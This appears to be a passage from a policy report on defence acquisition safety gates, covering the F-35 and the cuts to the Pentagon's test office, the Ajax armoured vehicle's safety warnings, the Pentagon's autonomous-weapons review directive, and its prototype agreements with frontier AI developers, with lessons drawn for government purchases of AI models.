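The Pentagon also paid for poor results under its maintenance contracts. Stassis's *Lockheed still paid $1.7 billion despite poor readiness rate of F-35s* (2025) reported an audit's finding that the Pentagon had paid Lockheed that amount by July 2025. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the programme had paid readiness bonuses for performance below what the services required. The share of time that an F-35 could perform all its missions fell from 38% in fiscal year 2021 to 25% in 2025. Air Force officials blamed part of the 2025 drop on new aircraft that couldn't perform missions because of the software delays, according to Marine Corps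 Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

### The test office loses half its staff

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to DOT&E. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help the Pentagon to field weapons quickly or use its resources well. The office had 94 staff. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth also told contracting officers to end the office's contractor support within seven days, DefenseScoop reported, and a Pentagon spokesman described the changes as placing greater trust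 in the military's combatant commands.

The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The salaries of 48 people are far less than that, so most of the saving was probably meant to come from the contractors. The expected annual saving was only slightly more than the F-35 programme requested a month later, partly to fix defects in aircraft it had already bought.

The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that a smaller DOT&E can oversee less, that troops will go into combat with badly vetted equipment, and that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save. The F-35's history makes the point about cost believable. But good testers can't do much about purchases made before their tests. DOT&E was at full strength for most of the F-35's history, and the Pentagon still bought hundreds of aircraft before the office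 had reported on them.

The office has shown little sign so far of becoming more lenient. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, a share comparable to that of the previous nine years. It found that four of the 11 systems it could assess were effective (36%), compared with 53% over those nine years. But the report covers the year to September 2025, and the cuts came only four months before that year ended, so the next annual report should be a better test. At the end of the year, the office was overseeing 173 systems, nearly four for each remaining member of staff.

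Testers carried out only three of the nine F-35 cybersecurity tests planned for fiscal year 2025, mainly because the team that does them had lost many of its staff. That team belongs to the F-35's joint test organisation, not to DOT&E, so the losses may have had nothing to do with Hegseth's order.

DOT&E's acting director, Carroll Quade, wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, development and operational testing, and to use data from all three. This could reveal problems while they still cost little to fix. It would also make DOT&E more dependent on evidence from the company selling the weapon, although Congress deliberately kept contractors out of operational tests.

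### The case for building early

Operational testers need factory-built aircraft, so some overlap between production and testing is unavoidable. The first argument for a lot of overlap is speed. If the Pentagon had built only a few dozen F-35s before DOT&E's report, each testing setback would have delayed the whole fleet, and most squadrons that now have F-35s would still be flying older fighters. A cautious buyer would have had to accept that for over a decade.

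Using a weapon also reveals faults that tests miss. For example, maintenance crews found some of the F-35's defects during inspections. GAO's own preference for iterative development supports the same conclusion.

If orders stop, suppliers may also lay off skilled workers or leave the business, and restarting production costs money. American Machinist's *Pentagon Issues $1.14B for F-35 Supplies* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon ordered $1.14 billion of parts and materials for 198 more aircraft without a firm production contract, to avoid later delays. GAO accepts that changing agreed quantities can affect costs.

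These are good reasons for some overlap, but the F-35 programme went much further than they justify. Learning from use works best when fixes are cheap to distribute, and replacing a cracking part in hundreds of aircraft is expensive. The leading companies that GAO cites as models do much of their early testing on digital designs, before building anything that would need a refit. Keeping the factory busy has also hurt the existing fleet. In early 2025 the last stage of the production line was short of more than 4,000 parts, and the same suppliers make the spares that squadrons need. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate how many aircraft Lockheed can deliver on time before deciding how many to buy.

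### What it would cost to stop

In October 2026 the Pentagon made a much longer commitment. Under a ten-year framework, it guaranteed to buy at least 850 aircraft for US forces, about half of those it still plans to buy, according to Seapower's *Department of War and Lockheed Martin Finalize Landmark 10-Year F-35 Deal* (2026). In return, Lockheed will spend at least $7 billion of its own money on the programme. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's chief buyer, said that the deal aligned "financial incentives with actual performance". EconoTimes' *Pentagon, Lockheed Set 10-Year Framework for At Least 850 F-35s* (2026) reported that Lockheed said it would keep production at 156 aircraft a year. Programme officials had told GAO a year earlier that the factory could build no more than 156. At that time, Lockheed couldn't meet a demand for 153.

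A long commitment may well lower prices and persuade suppliers to expand, but it also reduces the credibility of any threat to stop buying. Congress can still refuse to fund the deal, but it would have to go against the wishes of three services and a very large workforce.

A gate works only if the buyer can realistically stop the purchase, and for most of the F-35's history the Pentagon could not. As with Sentinel, it needed the weapon and had only one supplier. When the services did refuse deliveries, Lockheed kept building, and the growing number of parked aircraft became a problem for the Pentagon too.

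A government buying a frontier model starts in a better position, because several developers sell capable models and an agency can let a subscription lapse. That advantage shrinks as staff build their daily work around one model. An agency should therefore get a safety assessment before it gives thousands of people access, and keep a second supplier or an older approved version ready, so that it can act if the assessment is bad.

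## The Ajax armoured vehicle: safety warnings the buyer did not act on

Ajax is a family of six tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics, an American defence company, builds in south Wales for the British Army. The version also called Ajax carries a 40 mm cannon and scouts for other forces. The Pentagon bought hundreds of F-35s before its testers had reported, whereas Britain's Ministry of Defence had warnings about Ajax for years, some from the manufacturer, and still let soldiers train in vehicles that may have harmed them. The ministry stopped all use of Ajax in 2021, declared it ready for operations in November 2025, and paused training again three weeks later.

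### Two approvals and a firm price

When Ajax began, the Ministry took large projects through the stages of concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture and service. The main approval, called Main Gate, came before demonstration, in which the supplier develops the design and proves that it works. Main Gate was therefore roughly equivalent to Milestone B.

The Ministry of Defence's *HS&EP Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), an inquiry led by its director of health and safety, reports that ministers approved the first Main Gate business case in March 2010. Planners had 50% confidence that Ajax would enter service by early 2017. In July 2010, General Dynamics signed a contract that required it to meet the noise and vibration limits in Britain's workplace regulations by the time Ajax entered service.

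Ajax went through Main Gate again in July 2014, after budget pressure had shrunk the programme. This time ministers agreed to overlap demonstration and manufacture. In return, the Ministry secured £600 million of savings and a further £125 million discount. Officials also argued that an early commitment would reduce risk because General Dynamics would invest in production sooner. Demonstration then fell behind while manufacture stayed on schedule, which made the overlap harder to manage.

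The National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, puts the contract at a firm price of £5.522 billion for 589 vehicles. A firm price protects the buyer from cost overruns but does little for safety, because a supplier that can't charge for a redesign has a good reason to argue that the design is fine. By 2021 the Ministry and General Dynamics were in dispute over noise and vibration.

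The head of the Army appointed the senior responsible owner, who answers for the programme to Parliament and the Ministry's top civil servant. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the Ministry's purchasing agency, manages the contract, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) gives scientific advice. Officials elsewhere follow progress partly through quarterly reports that the Army's programme office writes on the owner's behalf, so they depend heavily on the programme's own account of its progress.

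The last formal step is to declare initial operating capability, after which the Army can deploy an Ajax squadron on operations. The Ministry set a date of July 2020, moved it to June 2021, and missed both.

### Years of warnings

General Dynamics issued an internal safety notice about noise outside the vehicle in 2014 and another about noise inside it in 2016. DE&S later sent the Army notices about vibration, and the Army's trials unit told DE&S that it was also worried about vibration. General Dynamics had a calculator for estimating crews' exposure to noise and vibration. Dstl warned DE&S in writing that the calculator might give figures that were too low, in which case soldiers could be exposed to more than a safe dose.

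In February 2020, the Ministry asked General Dynamics to fit measuring instruments to the vehicles for the coming trials. The trials began in March without the instruments and soon paused because of the pandemic. In May, the Ministry asked the Institute of Naval Medicine to take measurements instead. Soldiers resumed the trials in June, two months before the institute started its own. Meanwhile, the Defence Safety Authority, the Ministry's internal safety regulator, produced a document setting out concerns about Ajax and then retracted it.

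That summer, soldiers from the trials unit went to their medical centre with symptoms that they linked to vibration, and three more reported symptoms from noise. Crews in the institute's August trials also reported high levels of both. In the same month, while soldiers were reporting symptoms, the Ministry issued the safety case that allowed the Household Cavalry to start training. Both DE&S and the Army had to sign it, DE&S to confirm that the equipment was safe by design and the Army to confirm that it would operate it safely.

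By September, the medical centre had raised its concerns with the Army's chain of command, and Dstl had told others about a possible error in the calculator. The institute's first findings suggested a problem but were inconclusive. The Household Cavalry began training anyway, although the Army postponed a further trial after the trials unit objected.

In November 2020, DE&S banned any activity with the engine running or with intercom headsets, then made an exception for essential maintenance. The minister for defence procurement first heard about the problem that month. The quarterly reports did not mention it until early 2021. When asked why, the minister replied in *Ajax Vehicles* (Quin, 2022) that programmes normally have to overcome technical challenges such as noise and vibration during demonstration. That answer is inadequate because soldiers had already sought medical help by the autumn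 of 2020, so the problem was not confined to prototypes on a test track.

Some use of the vehicles resumed under restrictions in 2021. The commanding officer of the trials unit was the first in a line of "duty holders", officers who are personally accountable for risks to life and must pass upward any risk they can't control. That officer formally passed the risk up in June 2021, about 11 months after soldiers started going to the medical centre, and DE&S then stopped all use of the vehicles.

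Some of the noise may have been the Ministry's responsibility, because it supplied the headsets. Before the trials, crews had switched from General Dynamics' headsets to the Army's own model, and in May 2021 Dstl advised the Army to limit use of that model.

The Ministry was slow to use its money as leverage. *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) dates a series of discretionary payments to the second half of 2020, when the warnings were reaching senior officials. The Ministry then paid nothing more until March 2023. By December 2021 it had spent £3.167 billion, 57% of the contract price, and the Army had 26 vehicles, although General Dynamics had assembled and factory-tested 143. The Ministry had paid over half the price before it withheld anything, whereas the Pentagon held back part of the price of each upgraded F-35 on delivery.

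The head of the National Audit Office said that neither the Ministry nor the company had fully understood the programme's scale or complexity (reported in Fiorenza and Hawkes, 2022). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee told the Ministry to "fix or fail" the programme, according to Overt Defense's *UK Public Accounts Committee Head* (2022).

### Why the warnings stalled

The defence secretary asked Clive Sheldon, a senior barrister, to find out how information had moved through the Ministry. Sheldon examined the period from late 2018 to mid-2021 and found errors of judgement and "optimism bias" among senior people, but no misconduct. Colleagues too easily dismissed the views of those working directly on the vehicles, and some of them went outside their chain of command to be heard.

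Much of the pressure came from the schedule, because officials treated July 2020 as an "immovable" date for initial operating capability. The Army had strategic reasons for wanting to meet it, but Sheldon concluded that the focus on the date led to unhelpful behaviours. He also found friction between DE&S and Dstl, which he attributed to their different views of each other's role rather than to personalities.

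Staff often held back concerns because they didn't yet have firm evidence. Sheldon found that senior officials would have preferred to know about noise and vibration even when the risk was unclear, since they might have been able to help. Deciding which concerns to pass up is difficult for any organisation, because a minister can't read every worry from every trial. But it took a long time for anyone to put the separate complaints together and ask what was going on.

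Sheldon's terms of reference excluded the conduct of General Dynamics, and the Ministry's safety review did not include a legal analysis of the contract. So neither inquiry established how much of the fault was General Dynamics's.

Sheldon recommended many fairly small improvements and did not think the Ministry needed a wholesale reorganisation. By then the Ministry believed it had a "workable solution" to the noise and vibration. The BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review* reports that the minister who responded to the review said the project had "turned the corner".

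### Declared ready, then withdrawn

Ajax met every criterion for initial operating capability on 23 July 2025, according to *General Dynamics* (2026), a parliamentary answer by Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness. The Army confirmed the capability internally on 15 September, in a group under the head of the Army. Pollard's *Ajax Vehicles* (2026) notes that a senior DE&S general was not a member of that group.

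Pollard knew the programme's history. The day before he publicly announced the capability, he asked the senior responsible owner, the head of the Army, the head of defence procurement and others for extra reassurance. Forces News quotes the note he received: "the objectively gathered evidence shows Ajax is demonstrably safe to operate". He made the announcement on 5 November.

On 22 November, soldiers fell ill during Exercise Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain. The Army halted the exercise after eight days. Thirty-three soldiers reported symptoms like those of noise and vibration injuries, and a later count put the number at 35. Pollard paused training, and in December he stopped all trials too, after another soldier reported an injury. *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026) reports that Pollard withdrew the initial operating capability on 22 January 2026 and announced that the senior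 responsible owner was no longer in the role.

A ministerial review found that the advice to Pollard accurately called Ajax safe to operate but left out much of what officials knew about the combined safety risk, especially past vibration injuries. Although accurate, the advice misled the minister because he had asked for a conclusion and didn't have the evidence to question it.

In April, Pollard (2026) told Parliament that the Army's safety investigators had found noise and vibration levels below the legal exposure limits. They thought the symptoms probably had several causes, including wrong track tension, loose or missing engine-deck bolts, cold, poor air quality inside the vehicle and differences in crew training. In July, the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026) reported that a panel of 51 experts agreed that Ajax was safe when soldiers operated and maintained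 it within the correct parameters, though the panel also made 41 recommendations.

This helps General Dynamics on the narrow question of noise and vibration. The contract defined acceptable levels by reference to the law, and if the investigators are right, the vehicles on the exercise were within the law. The soldiers were still ill. A supplier can meet a clear, measurable exit criterion while users are harmed by something the contract doesn't cover.

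The Public Accounts Committee was less willing to accept that Ajax is safe if crews use it correctly. It said the Ministry was "placing unrealistic expectations" on soldiers while the underlying noise and vibration issues remained unresolved, according to UK Defence Journal's *Unrealistic expectations placed on Ajax crews says PAC*. The committee has a point, because soldiers on operations will be cold and tired. A safety case should allow for a slack track or a few missing bolts if these can help to make a crew ill.

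### Where Ajax stands now

On 30 November 2026, the Ministry published a review of the 2025 declaration, written by Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority. Simcock concluded that the vehicle's quality had been "well short" of what real operations would require (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*). He wrote that design and build faults had made Ajax unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. He also found many of the same shortcomings as Sheldon, even though the programme's entire leadership had changed in between. This counts against Sheldon's hope that many small improvements would be enough.

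Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). The Ministry accepted his findings, and the commander of the Army's land forces admitted that "we did not listen well enough".

The Ministry also added £2.2 billion to the programme's budget. *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (Lynch, 2026) puts the total cost at £8.5 billion. Pollard says the increase mainly pays for maintenance and support that the Ministry had always planned, and General Dynamics describes it as a long-term contract for upkeep and upgrades. The money also covers an automatic track tensioner and changes to make crews more comfortable, if these pass their trials. An opposition defence spokesman said the Ministry's investment plan had not accounted for the increase.

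Limited training has resumed, and Pollard says that the next steps will depend on evidence, not "artificial timelines". General Dynamics must report to his office every 30 days on its efforts to improve quality. But Pollard restarted deliveries in April, before the company had delivered the planned improvements to heating, air filtration and electrical power. *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that the Ministry had accepted 227 of the 589 vehicles by September. The Ministry may later have to modify any vehicle it accepts in the current version.

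### What more technical staff would have fixed

A buyer can lack technical insight because nobody collected the evidence, nobody understood it, or nobody passed it to the decision-maker. All three happened with Ajax, and hiring more engineers would have helped much more with some of these failures than with others.

The missing instruments in early 2020 are the clearest case of evidence that nobody collected. The Ministry already knew what it wanted to measure. It needed a contract that required General Dynamics to supply the data, and managers who would delay a trial until the instruments were in place. More engineers might have helped a little, by fitting the Ministry's own sensors sooner. There may have been a similar gap in 2025. Westminster Brief records an MP asking how many soldiers had suffered noise and vibration injuries on three exercises between July and the November incident.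 The MP had put the question in writing the year before and was still waiting for a reply.

Technical staff would have helped most with evidence that the Ministry had but did not understand. RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that a government that runs down its in-house expertise has to rely on what companies tell it. The exposure calculator is an example of this reliance. Engineers inside DE&S could have compared its estimates with measurements and worked out what an inconclusive result meant for the crews. Their place in the organisation would have mattered as much as their number, because Dstl's scientists had already spotted the possible error but worked for a different agency, which had a poor relationship with DE&S.

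The symptoms in 2025 are harder to attribute to a shortage of engineers. Noise specialists would have checked the readings against the legal limits and found them acceptable. To see the danger, the Ministry would have needed people who understood how cold, bad air and motion affect a crew. It assembled a panel with that expertise only after soldiers had fallen ill.

More technical staff would have helped very little, because managers filtered the warnings and the evidence never reached the person deciding. In 2020 the trials unit, the medical centre and Dstl had all raised concerns before the minister heard of any. In 2025 officials knew about past injuries but left them out of their advice.

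The American law on operational testing deals with this by requiring that Congress receive the same text as the Secretary of Defense. Pollard instead plans to make one named person in the Army responsible for operating Ajax and another for maintaining it, so that a commander keen to use the vehicle can't overrule the person who thinks it needs repairs. This should help with loose bolts, though both people will still be in the same chain of command.

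Pollard could also have asked in November 2025 for every medical report and every open safety notice from the previous year. That request would have been much harder to answer reassuringly than the question he did ask, whether Ajax was safe, which invited a yes. Similarly, an official deciding whether to extend an AI model from 200 staff to 20,000 could ask for the testers' full report and the log of everything that went wrong in the pilot, and get both directly from the people who wrote them.

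## The Pentagon's two reviews for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, when troops can start to use them in operations. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although some news reports have said it does.

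The directive is probably the closest thing the Pentagon has to a staged safety approval for AI. But its scope is narrow, and a model that recommends targets to a human would usually not require either review.

### Which weapons need approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the directive, ties the start of formal development to Milestone B for major programmes and to the preliminary design review for others. An autonomous weapon needs both approvals unless it fits an exemption. The exempt weapons are:

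- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

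Suppose the Air Force connects the invented radar to a gun that shoots down drones around an air base. The gun is exempt from the two reviews because it fires only at drones and an operator watches it and can stop it. The Air Force would need both approvals if it let the gun select and fire at people approaching the fence, or if it sent out an armed drone to find and attack enemy trucks by itself.

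The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities. An unsupervised AI agent that broke into an enemy network and disabled it would not need a review, however much damage it did.

Fielding includes any operational use, whatever the purchasing route, so a service can't avoid the fielding review by calling its weapon a prototype or by skipping Milestone B on the Pentagon's faster route. However, the directive largely leaves the service to decide whether an exemption applies. Pentagon guidance is supposed to require a written record of that decision, and the service can ask a working group of officials for advice, but nobody outside the service has to check the decision.

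### Who approves, and on what evidence

Three officials have to agree at each review. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the review before fielding. None of them belongs to the service that wants the weapon, though the milestone decision authority usually does. The working group that supports them includes lawyers, operational testers and staff from the Pentagon's chief AI office. Its members must all be federal employees or serving military personnel, which excludes contractors.

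| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement over force | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow it |
| Realistic testing | Plans exist for tests that include possible enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
| Lost communications | No separate criterion; the design must minimise failures and their consequences | No separate criterion; safeguards against failures are in place |
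| Legal review | Preliminary review complete | Full review complete |
| Later changes | No separate criterion | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and someone is monitoring changes in its data, use and surroundings |

The officials must "verify" that a weapon meets these criteria, which is a firmer duty than at Milestone B, where an official now only has to consider the listed factors. But much of the wording is vague. The criteria require "sufficient" testing and set no error rate at which a weapon fails. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some of this vagueness is unavoidable because different weapons need different tests, but it leaves the officials a lot of discretion when a service is in a hurry.

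"Human judgement" is also a weaker requirement than it sounds, because nobody has to approve each attack. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

This matters most when communications fail. The directive counts degraded communications and jamming as possible causes of failure. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask an operator, and if the link is down, it can only stop. But a weapon that can still finish within those limits may carry on without a link. This is a large part of the appeal of autonomous weapons, which the military expects to be useful where an enemy is jamming its radios.

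The services run most of the tests, and DOT&E, now with about half its former staff, oversees operational testing for major programmes. Testing the AI is harder than testing the rest of the weapon. The directive tells the research chief to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the weapon's non-AI parts. For the AI, the research chief and the AI office must derive testable requirements from the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include that AI be "traceable" and "governable".

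After a weapon's first operational tests, any change to it needs enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. An AI buyer could use the same distinction for a hosted model, retesting it after every update but seeking a new approval only after a large one. The buyer would have to define a large update, though, because the directive never defines "substantially".

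If the officials refuse approval, the service cannot develop or field the weapon. The directive has no procedure for withdrawing an approval, which seems a serious omission for software that may behave differently as its surroundings change.

### Waivers, and what outsiders can see

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole that the Pentagon had kept from the 2012 version.

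Very little public information exists about how often the Pentagon has used either the reviews or the waiver. In 2019, when the directive was almost seven years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the reviews. According to the outlet, either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or the Pentagon had waived the reviews for any that did. No later figure appears to be public, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the policy.

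Congress has gradually required more reporting. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces the requirements through three annual defence acts. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any with waivers. The 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

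The waiver notices must be unclassified, but they go to the committees and not to the public. Basumallik and colleagues also found that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell the committees if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. A weapon could therefore stay in use for years under an emergency waiver that Congress was told about only once.

Public information doesn't show how many weapons the services have declared exempt from review, or what evidence the officials had when they approved a weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a dangerous weapon, or whether weapons rarely reach review.

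### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without publishing it, in which case the defence committees should have received a briefing.

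It isn't clear which way a revision would go, because the memorandum calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, worried that speed would take priority. In a letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. He warned that the United States could lose access to bases abroad after an accident, and that an enemy might trigger one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

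Hegseth's statements give some grounds for that worry. In a speech in January, he said the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon is also preparing to use more of these weapons. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was pressing ahead with a new command Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

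The reviews are Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can weaken them without a vote in Congress. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Congress should write the revised rules into law once they exist. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules set by Congress could expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to keep them up to date.

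### A model that ranks targets for a human

Suppose an air operations centre gives a general-purpose model its drone video and intercepted messages. Overnight the model produces a ranked list of 200 possible targets and drafts a plan to strike them. In the morning an officer goes through the list, approves 80 targets in an hour, and sends them to aircrews.

Under the 2023 text, the model would almost certainly need neither review. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and the Pentagon could treat the model as a planning tool. If lawyers decided the model was part of a weapon system, it would probably make that system semi-autonomous at most. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes software that identifies potential targets, points them out to operators or prioritises selected ones, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets to attack. Semi-autonomous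 weapons still have to meet the directive's general rules on testing and design, but they don't need senior approval.

The model would need both approvals if the centre removed the officer and sent the list straight to armed drones, even if the software stayed the same. Under the directive, the requirement depends on whether a person selects the targets. The officer in the example did, taking an average of 45 seconds for each.

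### The case for extending the reviews

Supporters of an extension can argue that software that chooses what people look at has much of the influence of software that fires. If the model leaves a school off its map, the officer has 45 seconds to notice. A single model may also influence thousands of strikes, while the damage from a faulty autonomous weapon is limited by the number of units in use. The exemption also gives a service a reason to keep an operator as a formality, because it can avoid two senior reviews by having someone click once per target.

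*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would require a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Most of the fielding criteria would suit such software well, since a buyer should want to know whether a targeting model works under realistic conditions, whether its users understand its limits, and whether anyone will notice when its performance declines.

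There is also some evidence that voluntary guidance isn't enough. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the fielding review would have required them to settle the question of monitoring.

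### The case against

The most practical objection is that the officials could not keep up. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and three senior people cannot examine each of them properly. They would need expert staff, who are scarce. The office that teaches the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, and by February 2026 it had hired three. With too many cases, the reviews would either cause long delays or become a formality.

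Deciding which systems need senior review is also difficult. A pending U.S. Senate bill defines a "covered artificial intelligence capability" as, in effect, any AI that the Pentagon develops, buys or uses. A senior review with that scope would include AI software for ordering spare parts. General-purpose models make the decision harder, because the same product might summarise leave requests in one office and rank targets in another.

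Delay can also lead to deaths, since a tool that informs people may prevent mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an enemy position, so he authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He firmly opposes letting machines make the decision to fire in close ground combat, and the directive makes much the same distinction between informing and deciding.

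But his account also shows that a human decision gives little protection when the information is wrong. Ramos was experienced, took responsibility and had several sources that agreed, yet he still approved the wrong target. An officer reading a high-confidence list from a model could easily do the same.

The objections to a blanket extension are convincing, but they leave room for a narrower one. The Pentagon could require a fielding review for any use of software that proposes people or places to attack, and let a lower-level panel handle most cases. It could drop the development review for commercial models, because developers have usually finished them before the Pentagon considers buying them. Each approval would cover one model version for one use. The panel should test the software together with the officers who use it. For example, it could plant wrong targets in a practice list and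 count how many the officers reject in the time they would have in a real operation.

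## The Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI companies

A model that only ranks targets for an officer probably needs neither of the senior reviews for autonomous weapons, so most of the checks on it have to come from the Pentagon's purchase terms. Since June 2025 the Pentagon has signed prototype agreements with four frontier developers, opened an AI service to about three million people, and cleared eight companies to run their products on its classified networks. The law on prototype agreements includes a decision point that could serve as a safety gate, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon used it before deploying models widely.

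### Four agreements, with 1% of the money committed

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to help develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps without waiting for instructions at each one.

The awards are other transaction agreements, which are flexible and fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon often uses them to buy prototypes. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, prototypes include pilots and novel uses of commercial technology, so a model that is already on sale can qualify.

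The $200 million is only a maximum. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* shows that the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing. It committed the same amount to Anthropic (HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*), Google (EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI*, 2025) and AIQ Phase (EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities*, 2025). AIQ Phase is presumably the company through which xAI signed. In total, the Pentagon committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million.

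By the end of March 2026, OpenAI's record still showed a prototype worth $2.0 million. The Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and the potential value had risen by one dollar.

A small first commitment would suit a cautious buyer, because the Pentagon could try each model for $2 million and release more money only if the model did well. The money came from research, development and testing funds, which also pay for a weapon before Milestone C. Moving a model into wide use could therefore involve the same change of funds as moving a weapon into production, whereas a plain subscription would involve no such change.

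The announcement and the award notices contain no test conditions. The clearest published condition came from a seller, OpenAI, which said when it announced its pilot that everything the Pentagon did under the agreement had to be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies.

### What counts as a successful prototype

The Pentagon can give a company a follow-on production contract without a new competition if it chose the company competitively for the prototype project and the company "successfully completed" that project. Since December 2024, the legal definition of follow-on production has included putting a prototype project's results into "continued or expanded use". Extending a model from a few hundred testers to the whole Army would fit that definition.

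The law doesn't define success, but Pentagon policy does. According to DAU's *Prototype Other Transactions*, the responsible approving official must determine in writing that the project did at least one of these things:

- met its key technical goals
- satisfied the success metrics in the agreement
- achieved a particularly favourable or unexpected result that justifies production.

The agreement must state the conditions for successful completion, and safety counts only if it is one of them. Even then, a project might fail a safety metric and still succeed on another ground, because any one of the three grounds is enough.

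Suppose the Army pilots a model that drafts supply plans. Under the agreement's two metrics, planners must finish in half the usual time, and no more than one plan in 200 may leave out something critical, such as fuel or blood. In the pilot, planners finish in a third of the time, but one plan in 60 has a critical omission. The official could arguably still declare success, on the ground that the time saved was a particularly favourable result. To prevent this, an Army lawyer would have to write into the agreement that the project cannot succeed on any ground unless it meets the limit on omissions.

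The official can also declare success before the project ends and move the finished part into production. This makes sense if a model translates well but plans badly. But the service might then expand access before anyone has tested the harder uses.

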